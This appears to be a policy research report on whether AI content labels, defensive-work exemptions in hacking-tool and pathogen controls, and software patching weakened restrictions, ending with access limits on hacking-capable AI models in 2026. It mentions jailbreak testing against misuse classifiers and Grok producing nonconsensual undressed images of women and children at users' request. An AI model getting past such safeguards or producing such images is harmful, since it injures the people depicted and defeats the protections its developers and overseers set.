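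People can't easily identify AI-generated images on their own. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), participants who knew they were looking for AI portraits did only slightly better than chance. People scrolling through a feed look far less carefully than those participants did.

### From promises to legal duties

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. One of the eight commitments was to develop watermarks or provenance records for AI-generated sound and images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the pledges were officially meant to precede regulation rather than replace it (Wang, Huang et al., 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good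 on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The commitments remained in place after the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to work on provenance, watermarking and detection, but did not promise to remove all such content or to stop their tools from making it. The commitments ran through 2024.

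China and the European Union made labeling compulsory. Chinese rules that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata, and platforms must check for them.

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, companies that provide AI systems must add machine-readable marks to their output. Organizations that use the systems must disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*.

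A voluntary code offers companies a standard way to comply. Anthropic signed it and now puts a hidden watermark in Claude's text and C2PA records in its images, for users worldwide. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta accepted the code too. People who post AI-generated content may be less willing to disclose it, because posts with AI labels got less engagement in studies cited in a research review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026).

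### What the compliance scores measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 requirements and gave each company a point for every requirement that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

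Companies scored highest on watermarking and provenance, with an average of 92 percent. That average was inflated because many of the fourteen companies with full marks had no audio or image models to watermark. The eight companies that did have such models, including Apple, which scored zero, averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. This commitment is a restriction, since it keeps powerful models away from people who shouldn't have them. The scores measure what companies disclosed, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some signatories also hardly develop models at all. The low scores therefore can't show whether companies neglected this restriction and put their effort into the visible defense.

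For the same reason, a high score on watermarking is weak evidence that the watermarks work. A company could get a perfect score for its documents while most of its images circulated as screenshots with no record attached. Wang, Huang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company seem to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programs weaken demand for strict laws most when the whole industry joins, and the pledges covered most of the leading American developers.

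### Whether labels make everything else look real

If some pictures carry an AI label, people may assume that the rest are authentic. Researchers call this an implied authenticity effect. It would be a small version of the first claim, that defenses weaken support for restricting AI, because viewers would become less cautious when a defense is in place.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people to test how labeling AI-generated images affects belief in news posts. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. As intended, labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. In two experiments with a total of 11,044 people, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated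 Media Online*, seeing labels on some posts likewise made unlabeled content seem more authentic.

Labels on AI-generated pictures justify some extra trust in unlabeled pictures. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-generated and that 60 of those are labeled. About 4 percent of the unlabeled pictures are then AI-generated, down from 10 percent without labels. But suppose 10 of the AI pictures are deliberate deceptions whose makers have removed every mark. Deceptions then make up 10 of the 940 unlabeled pictures, a slightly larger share than the 10 in 1,000 before. A viewer who becomes less alert to deception because fewer of the unlabeled pictures are AI-generated is showing excessive compensation.

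People make a clearer mistake when they are more inclined to believe false claims with human-made pictures. An old photograph of a flood with a false date correctly has no AI label, because no AI made it, but the missing label doesn't show whether the caption is true.

People might also start out too suspicious, in which case a little more trust would be good. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who believed the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet about 10 percentage points lower, even when the picture was real. Labels did little to correct participants' mistakes.

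Labels may also do less to limit persuasion than legislators hope. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. Readers can judge a message's arguments without knowing who wrote them, so the result may not apply to a fake recording of a candidate.

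None of these experiments measured whether labels change support for restricting AI. They show that labels can make people trust other pictures more, which is very different from trusting the companies that make image generators.

### Whether labels replaced stricter rules

Governments considered several stricter measures while companies were promising labels. Few of the proposals survived.

| Stricter measure | What became of it | Main reason given |
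|---|---|---|
| US licensing of powerful models, and liability for their makers (Senate framework, 2023) | Congress has not enacted it | None; it never came to a vote |
| US ban on deceptive AI content about federal candidates (2023) | A Senate committee approved it in 2024, but it went no further | Opponents cited free speech |
| EU rules making it easier to sue over harm from AI (2022) | The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 | No prospect of agreement |
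| EU ban on tools that make sexual images of people without consent | In force since December 2, 2026 | |

Labels are not among the reasons. The Senate framework by Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called for watermarks as well as licenses and liability, so its sponsors did not see watermarks as an alternative to the other two. The committee that approved the election bill also approved a bill to require disclaimers on AI-generated political advertisements, and both stalled. If senators had wanted labels instead of a ban, they could have passed the second, weaker bill.

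Governments also didn't limit the public release of image models, but labels can't explain that because they came too late. Stability AI published Stable Diffusion almost a year before companies promised watermarks in the White House pledges. By then, people already had copies of a capable image model, and no government could recall them.

Two episodes come closer to defenses displacing restrictions. The first was in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. His veto announcement also listed AI laws he had recently signed, including one on watermarking. Listing them may have helped him look tough on AI while he rejected a stricter rule. But his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, and watermarks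 would not have prevented the harms the bill addressed.

The other episode is OpenAI's decision in March 2025 to relax its rules so that ChatGPT could make realistic images of adult public figures. OpenAI also said that every image would carry a C2PA provenance record. A company that thinks its images are traceable may well feel freer to allow more of them. However, OpenAI explained the change as a move away from blanket refusals and toward preventing specific harms, so the provenance record may have been a routine feature of the launch.

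No official or company seems to have publicly cited labeling as the reason for dropping a restriction. This is only weak evidence against displacement, because politicians rarely announce that they are settling for an easy remedy. Work on labels could also have taken time and attention that stricter proposals needed, and people's stated reasons would rarely show this.

Comparing governments gives a rough check on whether labels displace restrictions. China requires labels and makes companies register their public chatbots with the government. The EU requires labels and bans some tools. The US federal government has relied on voluntary labels and has fewer restrictions than either. Governments that demand more labeling thus tend to restrict more. They may simply be more willing to regulate in general, which could hide a small displacement effect, but labels clearly haven't stopped them from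 adopting other rules.

### Why labels don't help victims of sexual deepfakes

A faked speech by a candidate does its damage when people believe it, so a label that reveals the fake removes much of the harm. A sexual deepfake harms its victim even when viewers know it is fake. The person who makes one already knows, as do most of the people who share it to humiliate someone. Even with a label, classmates still see the picture, and the victim still loses control over how others view their body.

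A watermark might help a victim convince an employer that a picture is fake, or help the police find out which tool produced it. But in terms of the earlier worked example, the share of this harm that labels prevent is close to zero, so they give almost no reason to loosen restrictions on the tools.

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) cites research in which up to 95 percent of online deepfakes were pornography made without consent, and 99 percent of deepfake pornography targeted women.

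US legislators went beyond labels in May 2025 with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law does not limit who may build or use an image generator, so it is closer to a defense than a restriction.

The scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, showed the limits of both labels and removal. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X replied to photographs of women, and in some cases children, by asking Grok to undress them. Grok's account posted many of the results publicly, so it was clear that an AI had made them, but knowing this did nothing to protect the people in the pictures.

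Governments and X responded by restricting the tool. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. X first limited image generation to paying customers, then said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

The scandal also led to a law in the EU, which was already revising the AI Act to make it easier for companies to comply with. Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) reports that after the Grok affair, the revision gained a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude. The final vote in June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

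The ban restricts general-purpose image models as well as websites that exist to make such images. As Kitson explains, companies can't offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate safeguards against making them, such as ways of detecting abuse. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the labeling rules.

Officials rejected labels as a substitute for the ban. In the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that removing images afterward or being transparent about them "is not nearly enough". Michael McNamara, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the law, said the ban would stop the abuse "at source", whereas victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding an image.

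The same revision postponed the marking duty for older systems until December 2, 2026, though the Commission had proposed February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. So EU lawmakers delayed a defense while adding a restriction. They also postponed some other restrictions, and DW reported that critics saw this as giving in to business. But the Commission justified the delays by saying that technical standards had to be ready first, not that labels had made AI safer.

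Labels may still have delayed the ban on nudification tools. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring disclosure, although it banned other uses of AI, such as social scoring. The EU added nudification tools to the banned uses two years later, after the Grok scandal. Lawmakers in 2024 may have thought disclosure was enough. But a directive on violence against women, adopted that same spring, requires member states to make it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes. A simpler explanation is that lawmakers expected criminal law to deal with the people who made the images, and turned to the tools after Grok had shown how easily anyone could make them.

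The ban has had little effect so far. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available on the afternoon it took effect. The ten sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. It is too soon to judge the law after one day, but many of these sites risk little by ignoring it. The Commission has begun by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools off their services.

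## Exemptions for defensive work in controls on hacking tools and pathogen research

Governments that restrict hacking tools and research on dangerous pathogens usually write an exemption for defenders, because the restrictions would otherwise apply to their work too. People who fix software often have to write working attack code to prove that a flaw is real, and people who develop vaccines have to grow the microbe, sometimes in altered forms. By contrast, hardly anyone needs a nudification app to protect people from nudification, so the EU could ban such apps without hindering defenders.

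The exemption can then weaken the restriction. If officials can't tell who is doing defensive work, attackers can claim to be doing it. If nearly everyone covered by the rule can claim the exemption, the rule restricts hardly anyone. This could happen even if nobody felt any safer, so it is separate from the complacency described in the first claim.

We can judge whether an exemption did harm by asking whether it let through the conduct the rule was meant to stop, and whether the rule would have survived without it. An exemption that people abuse may still be worth having if the alternative was no rule.

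### The 2013 controls on spyware

*Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the controls on hacking tools to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt these controls. The Arrangement is a group of countries, then 41 and now 42, that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export license. It can't enforce its lists, so each member has to write them into its own law, and its own officials decide which licenses to grant.

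The new entry concerned "intrusion software", meaning software that evades monitoring or defeats protective measures, and that either extracts data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. The controls covered the technology needed to develop this software and the systems used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with it, but not the software itself. One such system is the console from which a police officer runs spyware on someone's phone.

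This last part caused most of the problems. A researcher who finds a flaw typically writes a proof of concept to show that the flaw is real. The Wassenaar definition depended on what code does, and a proof of concept does much the same thing whether its author sends it to the software's maker or to a spy agency.

### Why security researchers objected

The US government's draft version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required exporters to get a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. It covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks to find weaknesses, and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It also set a "policy of presumptive denial" for products that included or supported zero-day exploits,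 which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

US export law exempts published information, but this did little to help defenders, because responsible researchers report a flaw privately to the maker and don't publish it before there is a fix. Under the draft, that report could have needed a license if it went abroad. Showing the code to a foreign colleague in the same office could also have needed one, because US law treats this as an export.

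The bureau had asked whether the draft would harm legitimate research, and it received almost 300 comments. According to the Federal Register (2021), many commenters warned that the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". Companies that sold the affected products had an obvious interest in saying so. But Privacy International, which had campaigned to restrict spyware exports, also found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the draft lacked clear protection for research.

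The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In March 2016 it said the United States would try to get the intrusion software controls removed. That December the other members refused even to narrow them, but a year later they agreed to changes. A member of the American negotiating group wrote in The Hill that the aim was to prevent unintended consequences, especially any that would "disrupt internet defenses".

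### The exemptions of 2017

The revised list no longer controls technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The US rule defines vulnerability disclosure as reporting a flaw to people "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analyzing it with them, "for the purpose of resolving the vulnerability". It defines incident response as exchanging "necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with the people responsible for dealing with it.

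Both definitions specify a recipient as well as a purpose, which makes them much harder to abuse than an exemption for "defensive research" would be. Someone who sells an exploit to a broker can claim any motive, but the sale isn't exempt because the broker isn't responsible for fixing the software. The exemptions also cover only technology, so a spyware company can't use them to export a finished surveillance system. Another change narrowed the control on software. It had covered anything specially designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, but was limited to products designed for "command and control" of that software.

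Since September 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. A foreign researcher who privately warns a Chinese company may therefore also be informing the Chinese government, possibly before a patch exists. This is a weakness in the exemptions, which still cover the warning because the company is responsible for the fix. But keeping quiet would leave the company's customers exposed, so it is hard to see how a stricter exemption would help.

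### The US rule of 2021

The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the Wassenaar decision. The rule took effect on March 7, 2022, after a delay (Mohawk Global, 2022). It includes the 2017 exemptions and a broad exception that lets companies export hacking tools to most countries without applying for a license.

The exception doesn't cover the most heavily sanctioned countries, or government customers in many others, with some exclusions. Private customers in the countries of greatest concern, such as China, can receive hacking tools under it if they are banks, insurers, medical institutions or subsidiaries of American companies, or if the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Nobody can use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the product to interfere with a computer system without its owner's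 permission.

The requirement for permission separates defenders from spies quite well. A penetration tester normally has a contract with the network's owner, and an exporter can ask to see that contract. The target of spyware hasn't given permission, even when the police have a warrant, so an exporter who knows that a customer wants to spy on people's phones needs a license.

The bureau's estimates suggest that the exception covers most of the shipments the rule affects. In 2020, companies made 980 affected shipments in categories that already existed, and 120 of these would now need a license. In the new categories, the bureau expected about 1,010 shipments a year to qualify for the exception and 50 to need a license. In total, about 170 of 2,040 shipments, or one in twelve, would need a license. The 2015 draft would have required one for nearly all of them.

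These figures are rough, especially for the new categories. The bureau had no direct data on those, so it scaled down figures for computer services exports. The figures also classify shipments mainly by destination. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) describes the exception as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would be useful for only a narrow subset of exports. A small company that can't find out who its customer works for may apply for a license anyway or give up the sale.

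Without exemptions, the controls would probably not have survived in the United States, where the first draft failed and the government then tried to remove the controls from the international list. But the European Union had controlled intrusion software since 2015, before the exemptions existed, and the other Wassenaar members were willing to keep the original wording in 2016. The American draft was also stricter than necessary. Hinck notes that it removed existing exemptions for commercially available software. A more careful draft might have survived with narrower exemptions, though researchers would still have objected to the Wassenaar wording itself.

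### What happened to spyware exports

The controls have not stopped companies from selling surveillance technology to repressive governments, but the exemptions for defenders don't seem to be the reason, since much of the trade goes through the licensing system.

According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), EU countries received 320 applications to export surveillance technology in 2024. Of these, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications and only 18 for intrusion software. Officials approved 293 licenses and denied 13, or about 4 percent of the applications they decided. In 2023 they approved 330 and denied 20.

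Companies may not bother to apply for sales they expect officials to block, so a low rate of denial doesn't prove that officials are careless. Some particular sales are more troubling. For Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026), researchers requested licensing data from all 27 EU countries. Data from the seven that provided it showed exports to more than two dozen countries with records of abusive surveillance. Bulgaria licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for Azerbaijan in 2022, and Poland licensed interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. Both governments said they consider human rights, and Poland said its review had found no risk of misuse.

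Bulgaria also licensed the surveillance company Circles to export to countries that have used similar tools against journalists and activists, according to documents reviewed by Human Rights Watch (2026). The Commission publishes product types and destinations separately, so outsiders usually can't tell which technology went where. It doesn't say how many of the 18 applications for intrusion software succeeded.

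One loophole depends on what a product was designed for. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that get past a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Sweden's export authority told Human Rights Watch that such tools may fall outside the EU's definition, which covers only products "specially designed" for covert surveillance. MSAB exported them to India every year from 2023, although Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone there had used them to suppress dissent. Customers can have very different intentions from the designer, so a rule based on design is a poor guide to how people will use a product.

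### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has a much broader exemption. Its members promise never to make or keep microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", where "prophylactic" means preventing disease. Without this wording, the Convention would have banned vaccine production and most medical microbiology, and hardly any government would have joined.

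The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization that also made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. When American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts said the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the offensive program the following year.

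The exemption never allowed this program, since no vaccine research needs anthrax by the ton. But it gave the Soviet government a plausible cover story, and the Convention has no inspectors who could have checked it. Inspectors could check the limit on quantities more easily than a government's intentions, but the limit would still give only partial protection, because a laboratory with a legitimate small sample can quickly grow a large amount.

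American projects raised a harder problem. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. The Pentagon had used commercially available equipment to build a small plant that could have produced anthrax, although the plant made only harmless substitutes. The Pentagon also planned to reproduce an altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

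US officials said all of this was defensive, which may well be true. A country can use such work to learn how an attack would unfold and whether its vaccines would help. But the Convention separately bans delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict", without mentioning protective purposes. Officials in the Clinton administration had disagreed about whether the bomblet was legal. Its defenders could argue that a model built for testing had no hostile purpose, but any government with a secret weapons program could make the same argument.

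Secrecy made these projects look worse. Members of the Convention are supposed to declare their biodefense programs each year, but the US declarations did not mention this work. A foreign government that discovered it would have had to guess whether it was defensive. If that government mistook the work for a weapons program, it might have started one of its own, and the exemption would then have contributed to the arms race that the Convention was meant to prevent.

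### US rules on risky pathogen research, 2014 to 2024

The United States has restricted domestic pathogen research mostly through conditions on federal funding, which address accidents as well as misuse. In 2011 two research teams revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters of the work said that knowing which mutations made this possible would help scientists spot dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that the altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic.

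In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The pause initially stopped 21 projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, later allowed 10 of them to resume, five on influenza and five on MERS.

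Although ten out of 21 is a large share, the exceptions seem, at least for MERS, mainly to have corrected a rule that was too broad. Ordinary mice don't get sick from the MERS virus, so researchers needed to adapt it to mice before they could use them to test vaccines or drugs. The pause covered these experiments because they made the virus more dangerous to a mammal, but the adapted virus isn't clearly more dangerous to people.

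A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. It required a committee to weigh the risks and benefits before the Department of Health and Human Services funded work expected to create an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. The framework did not cover "surveillance activities, including sampling and sequencing" or work on "developing and producing vaccines", such as creating the fast-growing strains that manufacturers need to make enough flu vaccine.

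By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. This could mean that very few scientists proposed such work, or that the rules let too much of it avoid review. In March 2023 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended removing the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccines. This makes sense because an altered virus is just as dangerous if the scientist who made it was working on a vaccine.

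The most disputed case, however, avoided review because of how the framework defined a dangerous pathogen, so removing the exemptions for defensive work would not have brought it under review. In NIH-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, mice infected with an altered bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. (These viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.) NIH said that the framework didn't apply because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people.

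In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a policy that combined this framework with older rules on dual-use research. Universities and other institutions would identify risky experiments by the pathogen involved and the expected result, and federal officials would review the most dangerous proposals. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

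### The ban of 2026

The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, prohibits federal funding for experiments that could produce any of seven results and have serious consequences for society. The results include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition on such research.

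The policy has no blanket exclusion for vaccine work like the one in the 2017 framework. It says it doesn't prohibit the development of "essential medical products and medical countermeasures", but a footnote adds that their benefit "should be weighed against the potential negative societal consequences". In effect, defensive purpose used to be grounds for exemption and is now one of several considerations in defining what is dangerous.

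Suppose a team wants to know how quickly tuberculosis bacteria will become resistant to a new drug. A standard method is to grow the bacteria with the drug and study the ones that survive. Resistance to treatment is on the list of results, so the team has to consider whether these bacteria could do serious harm if they escaped. If the experiment might qualify as dangerous, the team and its institution must assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent a prohibited result.

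An independent body then reviews the proposal, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. An agency can request a 30-day review if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either needed to respond to a declared emergency or critical to national security. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said the rules didn't apply. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

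This arrangement is harder to abuse than the 2017 exclusions, but it puts more defensive work at risk. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will remain suspended for now. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

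Like Lipsitch, some other supporters of tighter rules have doubts. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that they fear the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban will "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar concerns among infectious disease experts.

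The society represents scientists whose funding is at stake, but the suspended tuberculosis projects suggest that at least some of the harm is real. Like the export order of June 2026, the policy can weaken defense directly.

The policy also has gaps unrelated to defense. It can't ban privately funded research, which would take an act of Congress. It also allows purely computational work, including using software to design new pathogens, unless a foreign country or organization of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone with federal funding proposes to make the pathogen in a laboratory.

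### Stated purposes and vetting

| Exemption | What qualifies | Did it let through what the rule was meant to stop? | Would the rule have survived without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, peaceful purposes | A justification, which nobody inspects | It gave the Soviet program a cover story; the American projects are disputed | No |
| US funding pause of 2014, urgent research | An agency head's approval of the project | No clear case | Possibly |
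| US framework of 2017, vaccines and surveillance | The type of work | No clear case, but few checks | Probably |
| Wassenaar changes of 2017, disclosure and incident response | A recipient who can fix the problem | No clear case | Yes in the EU, probably not in the US |
| US export rule of 2021, general exception | The destination, customer and use | No clear case | Probably not |

The lack of clear cases of abuse is only mildly reassuring, because people who abuse an exemption try to hide it, and an exemption that requires no application leaves few records. Still, the best-documented failures have other causes, such as secret violations, lenient licensing and poor definitions.

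Exemptions based on purpose work better for hacking tools than for pathogens, partly because pathogens can infect people by accident. A proof-of-concept exploit does little harm if only the software's maker receives it, so the sender's purpose and choice of recipient affect the danger. But an altered flu virus can infect a laboratory worker however good the scientist's intentions are. Purpose matters for pathogens mainly because it affects the benefits of the research, so it makes sense to weigh it project by project rather than exempt everyone whose purpose is good.

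Vetting also hinders defenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year want to do something that a rule forbids, 900 for defense and 100 for attack. If they only have to state a defensive purpose, all the defenders get through, along with perhaps 90 attackers who are willing to lie. Now suppose officials vet everyone, wrongly refusing 5 percent of the defenders and wrongly approving 10 percent of the attackers. Only 10 attackers get through instead of 90, but officials turn away 45 defenders and delay the work of the other 855.

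If only 10 of the 1,000 were attackers, the same vetting would turn away about 50 defenders to stop eight more attackers. That might still be worthwhile for pathogens, since a single attacker could cause a pandemic. It would do more harm than good for most software flaws, where defenders far outnumber the attackers who would bother to apply and delays leave users exposed.

Independent researchers are also probably wrongly refused more often than large companies, because the companies have lawyers who can fill out applications, while the researchers often work alone and in other countries. For example, the American export exception favors banks, insurers and medical institutions, but a freelance researcher in China qualifies only for disclosure and incident response. AI developers face the same problem when they offer their most capable hacking models only to vetted security teams.

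Vetting people also can't guarantee what they will do later. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's main biodefense laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, any sensible vetting system would have approved the attacker. Reviewing his research projects wouldn't have helped much, because he had a legitimate need for the spores. Limiting how much each scientist could hold, or forbidding scientists to work alone, might have helped more.

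The results also depend on who does the vetting. Bulgarian and Polish officials approved the surveillance technology even though they knew which countries would receive it. A government that reviews its own secret biodefense work has even less reason to refuse. The 2026 pathogen policy tries to deal with this by barring reviewers with conflicts of interest and requiring annual public reports, but the reports can leave out anything that might compromise national security. A project like the CIA's bomblet could therefore pass review without the public or other governments learning about it.

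## Software patching, biodefense and limits on AI models in 2025 and 2026

Some limits on AI models loosened in the months after Project Glasswing began in April 2026, but the reasons on record have little to do with patched software. If visible defenses weaken restrictions, the effect was likely to show up in those months, because companies were announcing thousands of newly found flaws while developers and officials decided every few weeks who could use the models that found them. By the end of November, Anthropic was tightening its limits again.

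### How access to hacking-capable models changed

When Anthropic launched the project, it said it was keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public because other developers would soon have similar models and defenders needed a head start. It also said a general release had to wait for safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary and stressed that the industry needed time to prepare.

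These reasons imply different conditions for ending the limit. If the purpose is to give defenders time, a company should wait until they have fixed many of the flaws they found. If the purpose is to develop safeguards, it can release the model as soon as the safeguards work, even if many flaws are still unfixed. Anthropic used the second condition.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
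| April 7 | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to about 50 partners | Safeguards not ready; defenders need a head start |
| June 2 | Anthropic admits about 150 more organizations | More critical software to protect; rivals will soon have such models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone | Better safeguards |
| June 12 | US government suspends foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | National security, without details |
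| June 30 | US government lifts the controls | A new safeguard against the reported jailbreak, by Anthropic's account |
| October 6 | Anthropic widens access for vetted security teams | Access suited to their work |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a pause in general releases of new frontier models | Misuse filters need to improve |

The release of Fable 5 on June 9 loosened restrictions the most. Anthropic added guardrails, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. It thus replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what most people could do with it.

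The timing gives some reason for suspicion. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later it announced that its safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". They may simply have passed their last tests that week. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch, and outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in releasing the model.

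Like the security leaders' open letter, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to the export order because rival models were already as capable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

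The government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls altogether, so some defenders regained access before the public did. The government also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

So better defenses were not the stated reason for loosening any of these limits. The wider access in October comes closest, but it was for defenders who still had flaws to fix.

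### How many of the flaws defenders fixed

Patched software would have been a weak argument for looser limits on AI models. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserved the figures for May 22, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November 2.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
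| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number still open roughly tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for each one that maintainers fixed. Fixing flaws at that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if nobody reported another one.

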